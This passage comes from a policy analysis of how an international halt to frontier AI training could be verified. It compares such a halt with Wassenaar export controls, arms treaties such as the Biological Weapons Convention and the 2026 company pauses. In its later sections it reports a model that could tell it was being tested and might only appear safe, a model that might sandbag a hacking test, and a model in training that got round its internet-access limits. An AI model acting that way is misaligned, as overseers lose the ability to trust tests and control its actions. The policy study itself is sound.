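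It would suggest that cyber tools were on the same path if states extended the Pall Mall commitments to tools they write themselves, or agreed that some tools, such as those made to destroy safety systems in power stations, have no legitimate use. The strongest sign would be a government closing one of its own programmes and letting others know, as Nixon did with the US biological weapons programme. More signatures on the existing Code would not be such a sign, because a state can sign it and keep building tools as before.

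For AI, the sequence would have to begin with the United States and China agreeing to limit how they use their models. They took one small step in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't restrict which models either country can train, but it concerns their own conduct rather than their exports, and it includes China.

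## Whether a training halt is harder to check than an export control

It is unclear whether a training halt would be harder to check than an export control on spyware. The halt would apply inside a country's own data centres, where foreign officials normally have no right to look, while an export control applies at the border, where goods have to pass. Border checks make export controls easier to verify for physical goods such as missile parts. They may help much less with spyware, which is a small file, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of expensive machines.

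### What Wassenaar members can check

Wassenaar has no inspectors or audits, so its members rely on what they tell one another about their own licensing decisions. Under the founding document, each member gives a combined report twice a year of the licences it has refused for exports of ordinary dual-use items to non-member countries. For more sensitive items, it reports each refusal separately and its total approvals twice a year.

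These reports cover only sales for which a company sought a licence. If a spyware vendor never applies, its government has no decision to report. Even a government that tried to catch the vendor would find it difficult. An engineer can encrypt the program and email it abroad, or carry it through an airport on a memory stick. Officials would have to read everything their companies sent abroad to be sure that no listed tool had left the country, and the other members would have to trust them to do it. The fullest public record of Hacking Team's customers came from a hacker who published the company's internal files in 2015.

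The cyber entries are not easy to verify, and the members agreed to them without verification. They could accept this because a secret sale of spyware usually does the other members little harm, whereas a secret training run might give a rival a decisive lead. Governments would therefore want far better checks on a halt than they have on spyware, even if a breach of the halt is easier to see.

### What a large training run needs

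A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export rules, takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which run at roughly the speed assumed here, draw about 10 megawatts. The 29,000 chips would therefore draw about 29 megawatts continuously for more than three months, and give off that much heat. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment of a size usually found on much bigger buildings. A program written to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

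Chips are easier to track than software. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

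Inspectors would also have more time to detect a training run. A spyware vendor can break an export control in less than a minute, whereas this developer's run would take 100 days. The developer could use a smaller site, but the same run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips.

### How better algorithms shrink the run

This advantage shrinks as developers find ways to get the same result from less computation. A common estimate is that efficiency improves threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

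The table shows how many chips a developer would need to run for 100 days to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the start of a halt.

| Time since the halt began | 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 16,000 | 9,600 | 5,500 |
| 2 years | 8,800 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 3 years | 4,900 | 1,100 | 200 |

The site drops below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites begin to miss it, after about 21 months at the slowest rate, a year at the middle rate and eight months at the fastest. A halt might slow these improvements, because developers test many of them on large training runs, but nobody knows by how much.

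The estimates by Ho and colleagues also leave out some ways of making a model more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that companies have turned to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computation on each question. This weakens any rule based on the size of the initial training run, because the extra ability comes from inference (running a trained model).

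### The November 2025 draft agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to account for distrust between the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

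Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, informants and short-notice inspections. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

At the speed and utilisation assumed above, a cluster of 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so someone could do an unapproved medium-sized run on equipment that is legal to own. About 18 such clusters working together could exceed the upper limit in 100 days.

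A single site with 290 chips could train a model above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling while drawing only about 0.3 megawatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. The ban would therefore depend heavily on officials having already found the chips. But a model trained just above the ceiling would not be at today's frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The low ceiling gives inspectors a margin, because unless algorithms had improved, a cheat would have to exceed it many times over to build a model more capable than existing ones.

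Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because a discovery that sharply reduced the computation needed for AI could make the chip limits obsolete with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step.

Research is harder to observe than chips, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. This might catch a careless developer, but a developer with a secret discovery could keep it out of any run that inspectors would see.

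### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a report proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict certain operations needed for training. They could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

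The plan shifts much of the checking from data centres to factories. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not. Koopmanschap and Barten broadly agree about factories. They think nobody could secretly build one for frontier chips today, and that even if the requirements fell, the factory would still be easier to find than the relevant data centres.

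Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a summary of the report, that one of ASML's machines travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice that shipment than a spyware file.

Existing chips are harder to check because data centres use the same ones for training and inference. The proposal is to phase them out as inference-only chips become available. Until then, governments would have to register nearly all of them and check that their owners were not using them for training. William Fithian told Nautilus that the chips leave long paper trails, partly because a business that hides a purchase from the tax authorities loses large deductions. Those deductions give an ordinary company a good reason to report its chips, but they would matter little to an intelligence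 agency.

Fithian's stronger argument is that a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would be very hard to disguise as another use of the chips. He says OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train that model, and that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI.

That protection would not last ten years by itself. If efficiency improved threefold a year, matching Astra would take about 11,000 chips after two years, 1,200 after four and two after ten. The trend may well not last that long, and a cheater would have to surpass Astra to gain a lead. But how long the pause can last depends heavily on slowing that trend, which is presumably why the authors say it could last a decade "depending on factors such as the pace of gains in AI training efficiency". They also warn, in the English version of their summary published by Mint, that countries might abandon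 the pause unless someone first takes a thorough census of existing chips.

### What a cheat could still do

A state could try to cheat by hiding a large site. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that governments could find every dangerous concentration of chips without much difficulty. This claim is based on the algorithms of August 2025, so it weakens as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. The 29,000-chip run falls within that range.

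Enough chips may be available for such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, about 35 times as many as the run requires, though most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public information can.

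A cheat could instead divide the run among several sites. With ten sites, each would need about 2,900 chips and 3 megawatts, which is below the satellite limit. The run would probably take longer because the chips would have to exchange results over slower connections, though developers are getting better at training with less communication. More sites would also require more staff, any of whom might reveal the run.

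Inference chips also make a training halt harder to verify. A chip with one model's weights fixed in its circuits can't train a different model, but more flexible designs are only said to be impractical for training, and inspectors would want to know how an engineer might get around the restrictions. Inference can also contribute to training indirectly, because a company can use an existing model to write training data or search for better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to screen all of the questions people ask models and the answers they get. It warns that this would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually all the relevant chips, since inference needs relatively few. Such screening would also involve extensive surveillance of the people using the models.

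Fithian acknowledges that the tools for a less intrusive check are still being developed. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to push the American and Chinese presidents towards a deal. But he told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei, who proposed in September that the industry slow down, has also conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

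Inspectors could still use cruder methods, such as switching off any chips they can't check, but these make a halt more expensive and require states to let rivals into sensitive sites. In this respect, a halt is clearly harder to check than an export control. A Wassenaar member reveals very little by reporting a refused licence, whereas an inspector who can prove that a military data centre is not training a model may learn a good deal about what it is doing.

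### How quickly the parties must find a breach

Finding a secret training run is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI models but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheats after two years of adding chips.

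The shorter the catch-up time, the more the parties must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stops being worth the expense almost 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable for nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and took several other figures from a scenario.

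Gan's model is a reason to prefer the hardwired pause to a halt that restricts training but lets companies keep buying training chips. In the model, growth in computing power shortens the response time. That growth would largely stop if manufacturers stopped making those chips, although better algorithms would still shorten the response time.

### Whether a cyber trigger would come too late

Inspectors can enforce a FLOP ceiling by counting chips and watching how their owners use them. But to check a capability trigger, such as the ability to attack a network unaided, they need the model itself, which is a file that a state can hide or copy. A capability trigger is therefore hard to check for some of the same reasons as an export control on cyber tools.

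A training halt may also come too late. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes how OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and then paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. If that discovery had triggered an international halt, Astra would already have existed when the halt began.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that controls aimed only at training matter less once dangerous systems exist. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

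Testing the model during training would help, but the model could pass the trigger for a halt between tests. Suppose a developer pauses at every tenth of a run to test the model, and the halt begins when the model succeeds in 25 per cent of its attacks on a simulated network. The model might succeed 20 per cent of the time when the run is 70 per cent complete and 50 per cent of the time at the next test. More frequent tests or a lower trigger would reduce the overshoot, but with a lower trigger governments would have to stop training on weaker evidence of danger. Even a well-timed test might underestimate the finished model's abilities, since developers often improve a model with further training and software tools.

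The test result may be unreliable too. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers worried that it might only appear to behave safely. A model could also deliberately do badly on a hacking test if it had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

*AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, argues that each generation of models speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. If that is right, setting a higher trigger to wait for clearer evidence would also leave a cheating party with less work to do in secret and give the other parties less time to catch it.

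Someone also has to report the result. OpenAI tested Astra and announced its own pause, which it could end at any time. Under a treaty, a laboratory that reported passing the trigger would halt its own next model and everyone else's, perhaps for years. A company with a comfortable lead might accept that, but one about to overtake its rivals would have a strong reason to delay the test.

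## Agreements and pauses that do restrict development

Someone drafting a halt to AI development can look beyond Wassenaar to agreements that forbid making things. Finke surveys nine international agreements, on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defences, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. In most of them, states limited what they themselves could build or do. Wassenaar's absence from the survey proves little by itself, since Finke was studying how agreements end and also left out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the strictest bans on making weapons.

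Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest to a halt. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear missiles and bombers, with detailed technical limits and elaborate checks. However, it mainly reduced weapons both sides already had.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent in one respect, because it set numerical limits on ships nobody had built yet. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches. They also started no new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A compute limit in FLOP would likewise set a maximum size in advance.

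The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it was leaving. By then, several parties had broken the treaty in spirit or outright. The limits also pushed the competition into cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number. AI developers under a FLOP ceiling could likewise shift their effort to better algorithms and inference.

### Four weapons treaties compared

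The four treaties that people most often cite in support of a halt differ considerably in what they forbid and whom they bind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the subjects of the other three are clear from their names.

| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | ABM Treaty (1972) |
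|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid development? | Yes | Yes | It forbids manufacture | Yes, for systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers |
| Whom does it bind? | All parties | All parties | Parties without nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| What are the exceptions? | Agents for protective and other peaceful purposes | Chemicals for industry, medicine, research and protection | Peaceful nuclear energy | A few fixed sites on land |
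| Who checks? | Nobody routinely; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | International inspectors | International inspectors, in states without nuclear weapons | Each side, with its own satellites and other means |
| What happened? | The Soviet Union broke it in secret for two decades | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining | Most parties complied; North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar; the United States withdrew in 2002 |

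The biological and chemical weapons treaties are much stronger precedents than Wassenaar for limiting development. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office, summarises the treaty's first article as a promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. A separate article forbids transferring them. A state therefore breaks the convention when it makes such a weapon, even if the weapon never leaves the laboratory. The first article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, bans development and transfer in the same clause.

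The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker restriction on development, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and have gone on designing new warheads. It is a precedent for stopping most countries from building a technology while the leaders continue. A similar treaty on AI would let American and Chinese companies train whatever models they liked.

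The ABM Treaty explicitly barred the United States and the Soviet Union, the leaders in missile defense, from developing certain systems. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began only when a system moved from the laboratory to field tests. The two rivals thus put the limit where they could check it without inspectors, since each could watch the other's test ranges but couldn't see into its laboratories. Satellites detected an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989.

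All four treaties let a party leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the other three require three months. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. This would give the other parties time to respond if a state outside the agreement was catching up. He also proposes that the agreement expire after five years unless the parties extend it or agree on conditions for raising the ceiling. If he is right about what states would accept, even a successful halt might be short.

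### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three official sponsors. Soon after signing it, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox while claiming to do civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Together with the military's own laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

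The first public sign that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected a breach, but it had no right under the convention to inspect the site. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

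The scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. The American government had checked its own compliance in January 1976, when the heads of all federal departments certified that they were keeping to the convention.

The weak checking was deliberate. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) write in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the signatories did not think verification was possible, but signed anyway because a violation would not critically threaten their security. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons added "negligible" deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. The United States could therefore still deter a Soviet attack even if it kept its promise and the Soviet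 Union did not.

That reasoning would not carry over to frontier AI if governments expect military superiority to depend on having the most capable models. A state that halted while its rival secretly continued would have nothing to fall back on, except perhaps nuclear weapons. The Soviet case shows that a great power can sign a ban on development and then run a huge secret programme, and that other states will tolerate weak checks only when they would remain secure even if a rival cheated.

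The convention still did some good. Most parties appear to have complied, and the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which made it harder to use as an open threat. Some veterans of the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have given them reason to doubt that, so a lack of verification can encourage cheating as well as conceal it.

### Export controls as part of a limit on making weapons

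The nuclear and chemical regimes also use export controls, but combine them with promises about what a state may make. Al Ramiah and colleagues had this arrangement in mind for AI chips in their Pause Button plan.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Suppliers promise to export such material, and equipment specially designed for processing it, to those states only if inspections will cover the material. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps common export lists. Since 1992 its members have generally required any buyer that the treaty doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities,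 not only the goods it is buying.

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any, and buys parts for 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to make fuel for a power station. The seller's government confirms that inspectors have access to the buyer's nuclear sites, approves the export and tells the inspectors about it. If the inspectors then find only 800 centrifuges at the plant, they can compare that with the number reported under the export control, and the buyer's promise gives them the right to ask where the other 200 are.

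If the buyer had made its own centrifuges, there would have been no export to control or record, and only the inspections could have revealed them. Building a bomb would still have broken the treaty. Wassenaar alone does not prohibit a country from making the items whose export it controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides dangerous chemicals into three lists. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous, which include nerve agents, for permitted purposes such as research and testing protective equipment. It may send those chemicals only to other members, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. These transfer rules support the limit on holdings by stopping members from supplying states that have not accepted it. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, which runs the inspections, members must declare their holdings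 within 30 days of joining and have agreed to surprise inspections "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a surprise inspection, and the OPCW relied on routine ones.

A loose export arrangement also preceded the ban on chemical weapons. In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies, a number of exporting countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls. The convention opened for signature eight years later. However, negotiators had been discussing a ban for years before the group formed, and the group never developed into the convention and still operates beside it. These facts weaken the sequence as support for defending Wassenaar as a first step.

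The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, joins trade and production in a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty limits both a country's production and its consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. A country that produced 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 would have a consumption of 90 tonnes. Since 1993, members have not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so if 10 of the 30 tonnes went to such countries, consumption would be 100. This rule discourages members from supplying outsiders, but a member that exported nothing would still have to cut its production.

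### Weapons and a general-purpose technology

One objection to using any of the weapons treaties as a precedent is that they leave civilian technology alone. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas that companies also use in inks and dyes. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans it only if someone intends it for a weapon, or if the types and quantities made do not fit a permitted purpose. According to an official summary on Indian Kanoon, an Indian legal database, members may produce and use toxic chemicals for industrial, agricultural, medical and other peaceful purposes. The chemical industry therefore gave up very little.

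A training halt would not separate uses in this way. It would bar a laboratory from training a large model to design medicines as well as one that wanted to attack foreign networks, and the same model might do both. The biological convention did not stop all genetic engineering above a certain scale. If it had, it would be a much closer precedent, but states would probably not have signed it.

Supporters of a halt can reply that companies and the public would keep the models they already have and lose only future improvements, some of which might still come from smaller models built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein shapes. That makes a halt a smaller sacrifice, but a government that expects large economic gains from the next generation of models will still see it as much bigger than giving up nerve gas.

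The Montreal Protocol is a better example of states accepting limits on making a valuable civilian product, because the chemicals it phased out were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Finke counts 197 ratifying parties, none of which has withdrawn. States could accept these limits partly because manufacturers had found affordable chemicals that did the same job, whereas frontier AI has no known comparable substitute.

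The ozone agreements are also the best case for starting loosely. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and binding limits followed only two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But the Vienna Convention was a treaty, and its drafters planned for later protocols from the start. Wassenaar has not moved to binding limits in thirty years. Finke would reverse the ozone agreements' order for AI because the technology moves so fast. The parties would adopt restrictions first and work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards.

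### Whether only non-proliferation has worked

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that only one kind of multilateral agreement on powerful military technologies has a strong historical precedent. They call it "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under such an agreement, a few leading states keep the technology and stop it from spreading. They agree among themselves on how to use it and share some of the economic benefits with the states that go without it.

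Such an agreement is easier to reach because it protects the position of the states whose consent matters most. It is easier to check because tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than watching what happens inside them. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

The same paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The obvious counterexamples all fall short in its account:

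- The major powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but not developing them, and almost nobody thought weapons in space would be effective at the time.
- The ABM Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology started to look workable.

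The ABM Treaty limited deployment and also banned developing several kinds of system. It is still a poor precedent for halting AI development, mainly because the two sides gave up something they did not expect to work well.

The claim is hard to refute partly because of its wording. Whenever a great power gives up a weapon, someone can usually say afterwards that it wasn't very powerful or that another weapon could replace it. The Washington Naval Treaty is the hardest case to dismiss this way. In 1922 battleships were the main measure of naval power and few admirals thought aircraft carriers would replace them, yet the United States and Japan agreed to scrap large warships they were already building. But the treaty limited the number and size of a familiar weapon, while an AI halt would stop everyone from building a new one whose value they could only guess.

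Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This seems too strong, because under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and the inspections continued for 13 years. Both sides again had a substitute, though, because they kept missiles that they could launch from ships and aircraft.

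If the argument is broadly right, Wassenaar is a precedent for limiting the spread of AI rather than halting its development. The paper classes it as a non-proliferation regime and says it is "generally regarded as very successful", although Lewis and Goldstein found no noticeable effect on weapon sales. A similar AI agreement would keep advanced chips and models from most countries while the United States and China continued training.

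Non-proliferation could reduce the danger if it comes mainly from terrorists or unstable governments, but would do much less if it comes from the race between the front-runners. The superpowers had less reason to keep racing once each could destroy the other after being attacked, because an additional warhead was then worth little. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that non-proliferation would not be enough if building each more powerful AI system remained worth the risk.

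Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss an older idea that would restrict the leaders. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists wrote in 1946, concluded that inspections alone could not make nuclear rivals secure. It proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous facilities. The Soviet Union rejected Washington's version of the plan, so the precedent is a proposal that was never carried out. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is the most feasible way to govern AI.

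### Criminal law on making hacking tools

Cyber law does restrict the creation of tools in one treaty, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires parties to outlaw certain hacking tools. About 80 states have joined the convention, including the United States but not China or Russia. The article covers producing a program as well as selling, importing or distributing it, so a programmer can commit the offence without sharing the program and before anyone has used it.

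The offence applies only if the program is "designed or adapted primarily" for a crime such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data, and the person intends someone to use it for such a crime. The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but thought this too narrow. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might find useful, since that would have included many of the tools defenders use.

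Suppose three people write the same program for breaking into a company's network. One is a consultant the company hired to test its defences, one plans to steal the company's money, and one works for an intelligence agency acting under a lawful warrant. Only the thief commits the offence, because the article expressly protects authorised testing and applies only to people who act "without right", which normally excludes officials using lawful powers.

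States gave up no capability of their own in this treaty. They agreed to punish criminals for making the tools, while their police and spies could go on making them. A state can join without criminalising production, because the convention lets it opt out of most of Article 6 if it still bans selling or distributing stolen passwords and similar access codes. The United States used part of this option.

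The newer UN convention on cybercrime contains a similar offence, which also requires intent. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. China signed in Hanoi, but its signature shows only that it is willing to outlaw making tools for crime.

A test of intent would also be of little use in a halt. An AI company that trains a general-purpose model does not intend a crime, and cyberattacks are not the model's primary purpose even if it turns out to be very good at them, so the company would pass both tests in Article 6. A halt would have to forbid the training run regardless of what the company planned to do with the model, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit applies even to harmless research.

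### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 two American AI companies stopped or postponed some of their own training, though no government required them to. In the type of activity they stopped, these pauses are the closest precedent for a general halt to AI development.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reported that the company also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. According to its *Path to Astra*, this pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare models for release, and the company held back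 its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped training because of worrying cyber capability, so a capability trigger can work, at least inside a company. But OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and it began releasing Astra six days after the large run resumed.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reported that a model in training had got round the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with software tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. By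 either account, the company was reacting to what its models had done, rather than to what a model might be able to do, as in August.

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a mass of data, so the model did not yet exist. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and was not responding to a particular incident.

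The six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month lead over Chinese models that Finke assumes. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Anthropic recovered some of the loss by continuing smaller research experiments during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work.

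Outsiders can't confirm the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a fair reading, but investors' lawyers are a poor substitute for inspectors because they are concerned with whether the company misled shareholders.

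Amodei wants American law to slow AI development, not halt it. He wrote that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let regulators block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but gives no figures for the thresholds. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with an exception for safety work.

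A law like that would restrict development itself, and it would bind every frontier developer in the United States. Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips and limits on China's use of foreign data centres. This looks like the nuclear arrangement, in which export rules support a limit on building weapons. But most of the countries that faced nuclear export controls had promised not to build a bomb, and they could usually buy what they needed if they accepted inspections. China has made no such promise about AI, and it would face the export controls whatever it did.

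OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something broader on 22 November. He wants an industry standard with a first limit on development and a list of what companies must achieve before exceeding it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its log perplexity is

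−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and a lower number means better predictions. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. Pachocki says that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, or about 45 per cent, and he expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, or about 50 per cent.

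A developer can measure perplexity throughout pre-training and stop when the model reaches the limit, without waiting for a hacking test. Perplexity falls fairly smoothly, so the developer is less likely to overshoot the limit between measurements. But Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could also train a model further on hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would then restrain pre-training without stopping the dangerous ability from growing.

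Companies would also have to agree on a common test, because each now measures perplexity on different data. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the first limit or when it should start. The proposal also leaves open who would verify that a company had met the safety conditions, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026). The day after the essay appeared, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from other laboratories.

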